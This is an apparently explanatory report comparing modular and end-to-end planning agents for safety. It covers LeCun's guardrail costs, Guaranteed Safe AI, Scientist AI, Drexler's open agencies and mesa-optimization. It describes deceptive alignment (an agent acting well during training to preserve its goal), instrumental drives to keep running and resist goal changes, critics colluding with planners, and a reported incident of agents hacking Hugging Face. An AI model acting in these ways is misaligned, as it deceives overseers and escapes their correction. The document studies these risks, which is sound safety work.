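# Separate, readable planners or planning trained inside a network: the safety case for each

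## What does it mean for an agent to plan outside or inside its network?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations of its surroundings and returns actions, such as chess moves, steering commands for a car, or edits to a file. When an action matters mainly for what it makes possible later, the agent has to plan, which means working out where different courses of action would lead before choosing one. Engineers can build such an agent in two broad ways. They can build a modular agent by writing a planning program out of separate parts (a search procedure, a model of the world, and an objective), each of which a person can examine or replace alone. Or they can build an end-to-end agent by training a single neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, to go straight from observation to action. They leave training to produce whatever planning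 the task needs, so any planning the agent does happens somewhere in the network's learned computation.

The difference matters for safety because it affects what operators can check and change. If the agent's goal is a formula in a file, they can read it before the agent runs and change it afterwards. Both are harder if the goal exists only as a tendency spread over billions of weights. Most real systems fall between the two.

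### The parts of a planner

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Textbooks write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Every agent has a policy, whether or not it plans. The policy may be a lookup table, a network that computes an action in a single pass, or a new search before each move.

A world model takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the next state, often with a score for the transition. The rules of chess are a perfect world model of the chessboard. Oh (2026) complains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that researchers use the term loosely. Some mean an explicit function that a planner can call, while others mean any internal representation that captures how the world tends to go. This report uses both senses, and the difference between them is much of what separates modular from end-to-end agents.

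The objective is the function that scores plans or outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, it takes the form of a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent's task is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Search generates several possible plans, uses the world model to predict where each leads, scores them with the objective and picks one. With 30 options at every step, there are about 590 trillion possible ten-step plans, so planners cut the search short and use a value function, an estimate (usually learned) of how good a state will turn out to be. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this pairing of search and evaluation in chess programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

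People easily confuse the value function with the objective. In chess, the objective is the result of the game, and the value function is a guess, made during the game, at what that result will be. An agent that acts on a wrong guess may behave just as if it had a different objective.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has all of these parts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it picks a move. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates continuations. At each position it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good values so far. After hundreds of simulations, the program plays the move it has explored most.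 A good value function greatly reduces the amount of search needed. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the 2016 champion program, and lost none of their 100 games.

A model-based agent has or learns a world model and plans with it. A model-free agent has no such component, and training adjusts its policy or value function directly, based on the rewards its actions bring. Model-based methods tend to learn more from limited experience, while model-free methods are simpler and avoid the errors that a bad model would introduce. A model-free agent's network may still have learned, somewhere in its weights, to predict the consequences of its actions, because "model-free" describes only what the engineers built.

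### A delivery robot and a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a floor marked out in cells. One route takes 4 steps and passes over one wet cell, where the robot might slip. The other takes 6 steps and stays dry. The engineers score each route by

cost = steps + *w* × wet cells

where *w* is a number of their choosing, and the robot takes the cheaper route.

| Route | Steps | Wet cells | Cost with *w* = 5 | Cost with *w* = 1 |
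|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the wet cell | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Dry | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The map of the floor is the world model, the formula is the objective, and the few lines of code that list the routes and compare their costs are the search. An operator who opens the program can see that one wet cell counts as much as five extra steps. Both routes cost 6 at *w* = 2, so lowering *w* from 5 to 1 changes which route the program chooses without changing anything else in the program.

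The separation also makes faults easier to diagnose. If the robot drives through a puddle, somebody may have set *w* too low, or the map may have marked the cell as dry, in which case the short route has a cost of 4 whatever *w* is. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but the faults need different repairs. The operator can tell them apart by looking at the map and the formula.

Now suppose the engineers use model-free training to produce a network for the same job. They set a reward of −1 for each step and −5 for each wet cell and let the robot practise on thousands of floors, while a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the more rewarding actions more probable. The finished network takes in a picture of the floor and puts out a probability for each direction. On the floor above, it takes the dry route. The penalty of 5 is stored only in the training program. Its effect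 is spread across all the network's weights, and no single weight controls how strongly the robot avoids wet cells. To get the behaviour of *w* = 1, the engineers would ordinarily change the reward and train again.

It is also hard to infer the preference from the robot's behaviour. The dry route on this floor shows only that the network acts as if *w* were above 2. Further tests could narrow the range. For example, if the robot accepts a dry detour of four extra steps but refuses one of six, it is acting as if *w* were between 4 and 6. Even this assumes that the network applies the same trade-off everywhere. It might instead have learned to avoid dark patches, which coincided with puddles on the training floors, and nobody would notice until the robot avoided a dark but dry mat.

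A mixed design can mislead an operator. Suppose the robot searches only two steps ahead and relies on a learned value function for the rest, and the wet cell is the third step of the short route. The value function was trained with *w* = 5, so after two steps it estimates a remaining cost of 7 on the wet route (two steps plus 5) and 4 on the dry one. The totals are 9 and 6, as before. An operator now sets *w* to 1. The totals don't change, because the formula scores only the first two steps, which include no wet cell, and the value function still reflects the old *w*. The robot therefore keeps taking the dry route, even though the written objective now favors the wet one.

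### From hand-written to absorbed

Each part of a real design can be written by people, learned in training as a separate component, or absorbed into a larger network.

The classical symbolic planner is at the hand-written end. Programmers list every action with the conditions it needs and the effects it has, state the goal as a logical condition, and supply an algorithm that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

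AlphaZero learns its move probabilities and its value function, but its search is hand-written and uses hand-written rules to get the next position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents its successor, MuZero, which also learns the world model, so its search calls a network instead of the rules.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) goes further by training a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) with no component for world modeling or search. The network still solved 99% of test levels in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

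A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant, is a large network trained on text, inside a loop of ordinary software that carries out its commands and feeds back the results. In its basic form, the agent receives its task in plain words and compares possible courses of action inside the network or in the text the network writes.

| Design | World model | Search | Objective when choosing an action | Value function |
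|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written, if any |
| AlphaZero | Hand-written (game rules) | Hand-written | Hand-written (win, draw, loss) | Learned, separate |
| MuZero | Learned, separate | Hand-written | Learned predictions of reward and result | Learned, separate |
| Recurrent network | Absorbed, if any | Absorbed, if any | Absorbed | Learned, used in training |
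| Basic language-model agent | Absorbed | Absorbed or in text | Partly in the instructions, partly absorbed | Absorbed, if any |

MuZero's search uses an entirely learned objective. When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, the rules supply the score. MuZero's search treats finished games like any other position and always uses the network's predictions of reward and value. The true score is used only during training, as the target for those predictions. So, as with the robot, rewriting the scoring rule of a trained MuZero would not change its play until training resumed.

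Search can migrate into the network as well, and in these two systems the training method encourages it. AlphaZero's training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted value *v* and the actual result *z*, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities **p** towards **π**, the probabilities the search produces from its simulations, so the network learns to predict the search's output. MuZero has the same kind of target, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it played Atari video games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to using the network's own move probabilities. They took this as a sign that the network had internalised the benefits of search. More simulations helped slightly on Atari, up to about 100, whereas in Go longer searches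 kept improving play. An operator who inspects MuZero's search therefore sees much of what decides a move in Go but fairly little of it in Atari.

Whether a network with no search component can plan depends partly on how planning is defined. Many textbooks require explicit look-ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues ask what one should then call a network that imitates this process almost perfectly. They prefer to judge by behaviour, namely whether the agent copes with new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more time to think. Their network did well on all three. This is a reasonable test of competence, but it is of limited use to an operator who wants to inspect a plan, because an agent could pass it without holding anything a person could recognise as one. Here, "internal plan" therefore has a narrower meaning. It means that the network's activations represent actions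 the agent has not yet taken, and that this representation influences those actions.

### Separate, replaceable, readable, specified

The word "modular" covers four distinct properties. A part is separate if it has its own inputs and outputs and can run alone. It is replaceable if the rest of the agent still works when another version takes its place. It is readable if a person can understand what it represents. It is specified if its designer wrote down its content instead of having the agent learn it in training. The robot's *w* has all four properties, so as an example it slightly favors modular designs.

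Different safety claims depend on different properties in this list. An operator needs a readable objective to learn what an agent is pursuing, and a replaceable one to correct it. An engineer who hopes to prove that the agent will never enter a forbidden state wants a specified world model, or at least a learned one with known limits on its errors. Without these other properties, a separate planner only shows people where to look.

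MuZero's world model is separate, since the search calls it as a function. Nobody specified how it works, and it is hard to read because nothing in training ties its internal states to the real board. It is also hard to replace, because it is trained jointly with the network that encodes observations and the one that predicts values. All three rely on the same learned representation, so the other two probably couldn't use the states produced by a world model from a different training run. AlphaZero's network is easier to replace because AlphaZero's parts exchange ordinary board positions. Any function that turns a position into move probabilities and a value could take the network's place, however opaque that function was inside.

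Oh treats replaceability as a main attraction of world models because engineers can give an agent a new goal without reteaching it how its surroundings respond to actions. That seems right for the world model, but a learned value function can't be reused in the same way, as the robot with the two-step search showed, because it was trained for a particular objective.

A part can also be readable even if nobody specified it. Silver and colleagues mention earlier work in which Beal and Smith had a program learn the value of each chess piece by playing itself, starting from random numbers. Anyone can read the values that training produced. A readable plan can also be inside a network rather than in a separate component. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located future moves in particular channels of a Sokoban network that had no built-in planner.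 In contrast, the reward in model-free training is specified exactly but is not part of the deployed agent. A designer can also choose differently for different parts. The architecture outlined in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) combines a hard-wired cost with a learned world model and a trainable estimate of future costs.

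## Which agent designs keep planning separate for the sake of safety?

Researchers who want to keep planning separate for safety disagree about where to put the safeguard. Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher, would build it into the cost function that the agent's planner minimises. Of three other proposals, one puts it in a mathematical check around the agent, another in a predictor with no goals of its own, and the third in a division of labour where people choose between competing plans.

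### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides an agent into six modules.

| Module | What it does | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task at hand and sets subgoals | Learned, by a method LeCun leaves open |
| Perception | Turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state | Learned |
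| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the states that actions would lead to | Learned, largely by observation |
| Cost | Scores a state with a single number | Part hard-wired, part learned |
| Short-term memory | Stores states together with their costs | Filled as the agent acts and plans |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and picks the cheapest | Search, plus a learned policy for quick reactions |

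To plan, the actor searches for the actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that minimise the total cost of the states the world model predicts:

C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Here s[t] is the state at step *t*, Pred is the world model and C is the cost. The agent carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in an action would affect the total cost and adjust the plan.

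The cost has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The intrinsic cost, IC, is a weighted sum u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) of basic drives. For a robot, these might include penalties for a low battery, excessive force on its body or coming close to a fire. The critic, TC, is a value function that learns to predict future intrinsic cost from the present state. In the simplest scheme, training reduces the squared difference ‖IC(s at time τ+δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖². Like the delivery robot's value function, the critic can differ from the written cost. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift.

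The 2022 paper mentions "safety guardrails" once, in passing, but they are central to *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture in which LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". He now divided the objective into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms that ensure safety. The guardrail terms score every state in the predicted sequence, at every level of planning. On a trip from New York to Paris, for example, they would score both the overall plan to get to the airport and the smaller steps of going down to the street and finding a taxi.

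LeCun contrasted this with language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The formula assumes that a model cannot repair an earlier mistake.

### How well would the guardrails hold?

A planner will break a guardrail expressed as a penalty whenever breaking it saves more than the penalty. For example, the delivery robot incurs a penalty of 5 for entering a wet cell, so it drives through the puddle if the dry detour takes six extra steps. Engineers who want an outright ban must set the penalty higher than any possible saving, or make the program discard forbidden routes before it compares the rest.

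The agent also doesn't always plan. LeCun calls planning Mode-2 and adds Mode-1, which needs less computation because a policy network chooses actions directly from the state, without using the world model or the cost module. The network learns by imitating the results of planning. He expects agents to use Mode-1 for familiar skills, because they have only one world model and can plan only one complex task at a time. In Mode-1, the guardrails therefore work only to the extent that the network has learned to imitate plans made under them.

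*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay, points out that people can change the agent's motivations only through the configurator. The intrinsic cost is immutable, so operators have to work through the weights u₁, …, uₖ, which the configurator sets. Yet Meta AI listed building and training the configurator among the parts of the architecture still to be defined. If a learned configurator can set a guardrail's weight to zero, the guardrail stops working even though its code is unchanged. LeCun recognises the danger and suggests allowing only simple adjustments to the intrinsic cost. That would help only if the guardrail weights also had a minimum above zero.

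A more basic problem is what to write in the guardrail terms. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on this question, first argues that several of the drives LeCun suggests would work against human control. An agent penalized for a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep running, gain resources and prevent changes to its goals. Byrnes thinks deleting the battery term wouldn't solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same effect.

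LeCun also suggests drives that would make the agent kind, such as a lower cost when people nearby are joyful. He doesn't say how to write one, so Byrnes describes how engineers might try. They could pay people to label video frames ("Is a human in pain right now?"), train a network to predict the labels, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The term would be fixed, but nobody would have specified its content. The planner would search for whatever states the network scores well, including states unlike any labelled frame. Byrnes's examples are a roomful of people strapped to beds on heroin drips and praising the agent, and a film whose odd textures happen to produce extreme scores. A better planner would make this problem worse because it would find more of the network's errors.

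A commenter on *Safety Implications* adds that people are complicated and hard to identify in a learned world model, whose representations may keep shifting. This complicates a design that depends on an immutable cost, because the cost terms take the world model's states as input. If further training changes how those states represent a nearby person, a term may stop detecting people even though its code hasn't changed.

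Defenders of the design have some good answers. *Safety Implications* itself expects interpretability to become much easier, because the agent plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. If researchers can decode the predicted states, operators can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent acts. The essay concedes that this requires the modules to keep to their roles during training, which LeCun assumes but doesn't defend. As for the unwritten terms, one commenter concluded from LeCun's part in a 2019 online debate that he doesn't think in terms of getting an AI's values right in advance, but relies on a series of safeguards that let people recover when a system behaves badly.

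Another fair defence is that a vision paper leaves everything sketchy, but Byrnes anticipates this and rejects it. He writes that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, they would have to settle how to keep it under control before continuing with the other work. The two sides agree that the guardrail terms don't exist yet. They disagree about whether engineers can safely find them by trial and error, which depends on whether the early failures would be small enough to correct.

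### AMI Labs and the incidents of 2026

LeCun is now trying to build the architecture commercially. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round in European history, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. AMI Labs plans applications in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, though LeCun warned in June that human-level systems would not arrive the following year. The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously as a business, but it isn't evidence that the guardrails work.

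LeCun's comments on recent accidents are more relevant to the safety claim. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He may be right about the security failure, but if the agents were following instructions when they broke into another company, their objective was also missing a term. LeCun's planner would have avoided the break-in only if someone had written a guardrail against break-ins and the world model had recognised this as one.

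LeCun has also softened his view of language models. In 2024 he said that they could not be controlled or made non-toxic. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still thinks that robots need a completely new kind of system. But if fine-tuning works as well as he now suggests, the case for his architecture depends more on what it could do than on any safety advantage.

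### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard outside the agent, made of three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses both to check the AI system or one of its outputs, and returns either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

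The AI system itself can be of any design, even one that nobody can interpret, so an end-to-end agent could qualify as long as the parts of the checker are sound. This weakens the argument for modular agents in particular, since it suggests that operators could get a readable world model and objective without building either into the agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also recognise that guarantees vary widely in strength, and they rank the options for each part.

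| Part | Weak options | Strong options |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited, or models proved consistent with physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions, or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier | Ad hoc or standardised tests | A sound bound on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof short enough for people to read |

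LeCun's learned world model would rank near the bottom of this ranking because it is a trained simulator. A safety specification also differs from his guardrail costs, because Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, leaving nothing to gain from pushing further. A planner that minimises a cost may always gain by lowering it a little more.

The paper gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of meeting the specification. Raising that to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a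 million. LeCun uses a formula of the same form to argue against language models, but it applies equally to long plans that his own agent would make with an imperfect world model. His agent can correct many errors by replanning after each action, but not irreversible ones.

The second reply, which is less convincing, is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. The accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, where nobody can audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing things a person might do and making the verifier check every one. But a short list might omit what the person actually does, and lengthening it would rule out many useful plans.

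Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and probably the best argument for the programme, but it also means that the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions.

Specifications raise similar problems. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and an easily measured proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it. The paper's near-term examples are so much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where David Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*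 (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part chooses actions. The safety claim is that a system with no goals has no reason to resist its operators.

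Keeping several theories in play should also make the system more cautious. For a proposed action *a* and data *D*, the probability of harm is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T)

where the sum runs over all theories *T*. Suppose that two theories explain the data equally well. One predicts no harm from a new drug, and the other predicts a 20% chance. A system that had settled on the first theory would report no risk, while a system that weighs both would report 10%. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so researchers would train a neural network to approximate P(T | D). Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the true value as the network grows or trains for longer. That says little about how far off a particular network is when somebody relies on it.

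Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the system: speeding up scientific research, acting as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the predicted risk is too high, and helping to build still more capable AI safely. As a guardrail, the system would be a separate checker that could be placed around an agent of any design.

They also recognise that a predictor might acquire goals, or influence the world in subtler ways. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, so a system trained to have its forecasts come true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. To reduce the risk, they suggest measures such as fixing the training objective independently of real-world interactions and asking only about hypothetical situations.

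Users could also add the search and objective that the Scientist AI lacks, which is harder to prevent by training. Somebody could write a short program that lists possible actions, queries the Scientist AI for the one most likely to achieve a goal, and carries it out. Together, the program and the predictor would be a modular agent. The safety of the system therefore depends partly on who can query it and what they may connect to it. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors.

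### Drexler's services and open agencies

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that AI could become extremely capable as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. The services would mostly pass finished work to one another. People could then have the benefits of very capable AI without building any single system that pursues long-term goals in the world.

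His open agency model of 2023 applies this to planning. Some AI models propose plans, others predict the plans' effects and criticise them, and people choose one. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in limited steps while others monitor the results. The systems exchange plans and criticisms in a form that people can read, although the systems themselves may be entirely opaque. This approach therefore relies less on interpretability than LeCun's design does, but people can judge only what the written plan includes.

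*Safety Implications* predicts that most safety-relevant properties will emerge from interactions between the parts and will not be predictable in advance. This seems to apply even more strongly here. Services that are harmless alone could pursue a long-term goal once somebody connects them in a loop. Planners and critics could also collude, with critics approving plans they should reject. Drexler answers that collusion among many systems is fragile, because developers can train them differently, restrict what they know about one another and reward them for exposing each other's errors. This is plausible if the systems differ, but much less so if they are all copies of one underlying model, because the copies may share blind spots without coordinating.

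## Does a written objective keep a network from learning its own?

Even if an agent's planner has a written objective, training could give the agent a goal that nobody wrote, because most modular agents also have learned parts. The standard account of this risk is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper suggests that building search into an agent would reduce the risk, but its argument needs more assumptions than it states.

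### Base objective and mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

Training is an optimizer too. It searches through possible weights for those that score well on a base objective, such as expected reward. What it finds may be a bundle of heuristics, or it may be a network that itself searches. In the second case the network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective that its search uses is the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship as

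θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

When a network arrives at its policy by optimizing its own objective (a mesa-objective), the written base objective scores only the policy. Two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training tasks therefore get the same score, so training does not favour the intended one.

Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and they lead to different behavior only when the agent meets, for example, a blue door and a red chair. Sometimes training fails to separate two goals even though the data contain enough information to tell them apart. If pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light, the timing shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that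 maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light, so training can produce either.

Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and "outer alignment" to mean matching the base objective to what the designers want. They draw an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food, love and comfort, and who sometimes decide against having children. They add that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

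"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. Here a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training in order to keep its objective. In the paper's example, an agent runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three.

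### What built-in search could change

Hubinger and colleagues argue that hard-coded optimization, meaning a search procedure that engineers write into the agent, might make mesa-optimizers less likely. If the agent already has a tree search, its network gains less from learning to search.

A separate planner also gives designers access to the objective. They can write the objective themselves, or train a network directly to predict the base reward and have the coded search use its predictions. Direct training rewards accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to better actions, whereas training an end-to-end agent rewards whatever internal scoring produces good actions.

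The second claim needs qualifying when the objective is a learned model, because training doesn't fully determine how that model scores situations outside the ones it was trained on. A reward model trained in the mazes with red doors could score red chairs highly, and the coded search would then look for red chairs. This applies less to a formula that people wrote, although the formula still needs a world model that can tell doors from chairs.

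### A toy model of learned search

The claim that coded search makes learned search less likely can be checked against a simple model in the same paper. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them tuning heuristics, but then it has to divide them among all *N* situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on producing a network that does *x* bits of search for itself, in whatever situation it meets. The best amount of learned search is

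x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. The numbers here and the extension that follows them are this report's own. Let P = 1000 and f(x) = x². The total is highest where its slope, 1 − 2x/N, is zero, so x* = N/2.

| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Learned search (*x**) | Tuning per situation | Total bits | Total without learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
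| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |

Learned search improves the total by only 2.5% when there are 10 kinds of situation, but by 40% when there are 40, because tuning is divided among more kinds of situation while search can focus on the current one. In this model, varied environments therefore favour mesa-optimizers.

Now give the agent *h* bits of coded search in every situation. The quantity to maximise becomes

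(P − f(x))/N + x + h

The extra term adds the same amount to every option, so x* doesn't change. With N = 40 and h = 10, the total rises from 35 to 45 bits, but the best network still does 20 bits of its own search. In this model, coded search improves the agent without making a mesa-optimizer less likely.

The protection needs a further assumption. It could be that search has diminishing returns. Suppose only the first 30 bits of search in a situation are useful, whether engineers coded them or the network learned them. With N = 40, adding 20 bits of coded search then lowers x* from 20 to 10, and adding 30 bits lowers it to zero. It could also be that the engineers have a fixed performance target. If they need 35 bits and have no coded search, only a network with x = 20 reaches the target. With 10 bits of coded search, tuning alone reaches it, since 25 + 10 = 35. A network that searches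 would also reach it, but the target no longer requires one.

The fixed target fits Hubinger and colleagues' verbal argument, which starts from a required level of performance, although their formula maximises performance instead. Whether search has diminishing returns depends on the task. MuZero, for instance, gained much more from longer searches in Go than in Atari games. Coded search would presumably offer less protection in tasks like Go, which are also the tasks where people most want a planner.

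### Which learned parts could carry an objective?

The model also treats coded and learned search as independent, which they aren't in AlphaZero's family of programs. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine of this type, has a coded tree search and a learned policy network that proposes moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the policy network has itself learned to look ahead in some positions. The coded search may have encouraged this through training. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict the tree search's output, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes, and a network that looks ahead can predict that output better.

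Look-ahead alone doesn't show that the policy network has its own objective. If it had one, the network could influence the agent mainly by giving some moves a low probability. The tree search spends little time on those moves, so the written objective might never properly score a good plan. The network can also preserve an old objective, because it imitates searches that used the written objective in force during training.

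The critic, or value function, represents an objective more directly, since its job is to score states. It can cause trouble without doing any internal search. It learns to predict future reward from whatever features predicted reward during training, and the coded search then chooses actions that lead to states the critic scores highly. LeCun's critic has the same weakness, even though the intrinsic cost used alongside it is fixed.

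A world model has the least obvious reason to acquire goals, because training rewards it only for correctly predicting what happens next. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could acquire them by learning to predict people. This involves modelling how people choose actions to reach their goals, and a network that can do this might use the same machinery to pursue an objective of its own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise holds that mesa-optimization can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent (adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error), even one that only predicts the next word. Both works argue that this could happen, but neither gives an example of a world model that acquired an objective this way.

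A more ordinary risk arises if engineers train the world model on the performance of the whole agent. Suppose delivery robots keep getting stuck on doormats. The training score penalises late deliveries, but the route formula has no term for doormats. A mapping network trained on that score could learn to mark doormats as wet, so that the robot avoids them and delivers on time. The formula would be unchanged and still readable, but the reason the robot avoids doormats would lie in the map's false labels. Training the map only on whether cells are really wet would remove this incentive.

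Hubinger and colleagues list three further conditions for deceptive alignment: the mesa-optimizer's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must be able to model what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A small critic trained to predict scores in a warehouse seems unlikely to meet any of them. A large language model used to propose plans or predict their effects is harder to rule out, since it may know a lot about how developers train AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a stock forecaster, which could learn about its own situation by reading about AI technology to value companies.

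### Would training produce inner search at all?

This matters less if networks rarely learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search partly because it is compact. A list of the turns through one long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training process biased toward short descriptions might produce the procedure even if the network is trained on only one maze.

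The online essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes this. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce and computer time is plentiful. Gradient descent works under nearly the opposite conditions. It adjusts the weights to get the best result from a network whose size, number of steps and memory are fixed. Any computation used to compare candidate plans can't be used to run better heuristics. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce something more like a thermostat, which maps a reading directly to a response, than a program that examines many options.

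Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They think a penalty on running time would discourage mesa-optimizers, but warn that it might make any that still arose less well aligned, because pursuing a simple proxy takes less computation than working out how each action serves the base objective.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* that the essay's picture of search is too narrow. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle splits the trip into smaller problems, solves each in much the same way, and uses rules of thumb that work for many destinations, rather than comparing thousands of complete routes. This kind of search takes less computation, and a network could store it compactly because one procedure can serve for every sub-problem.

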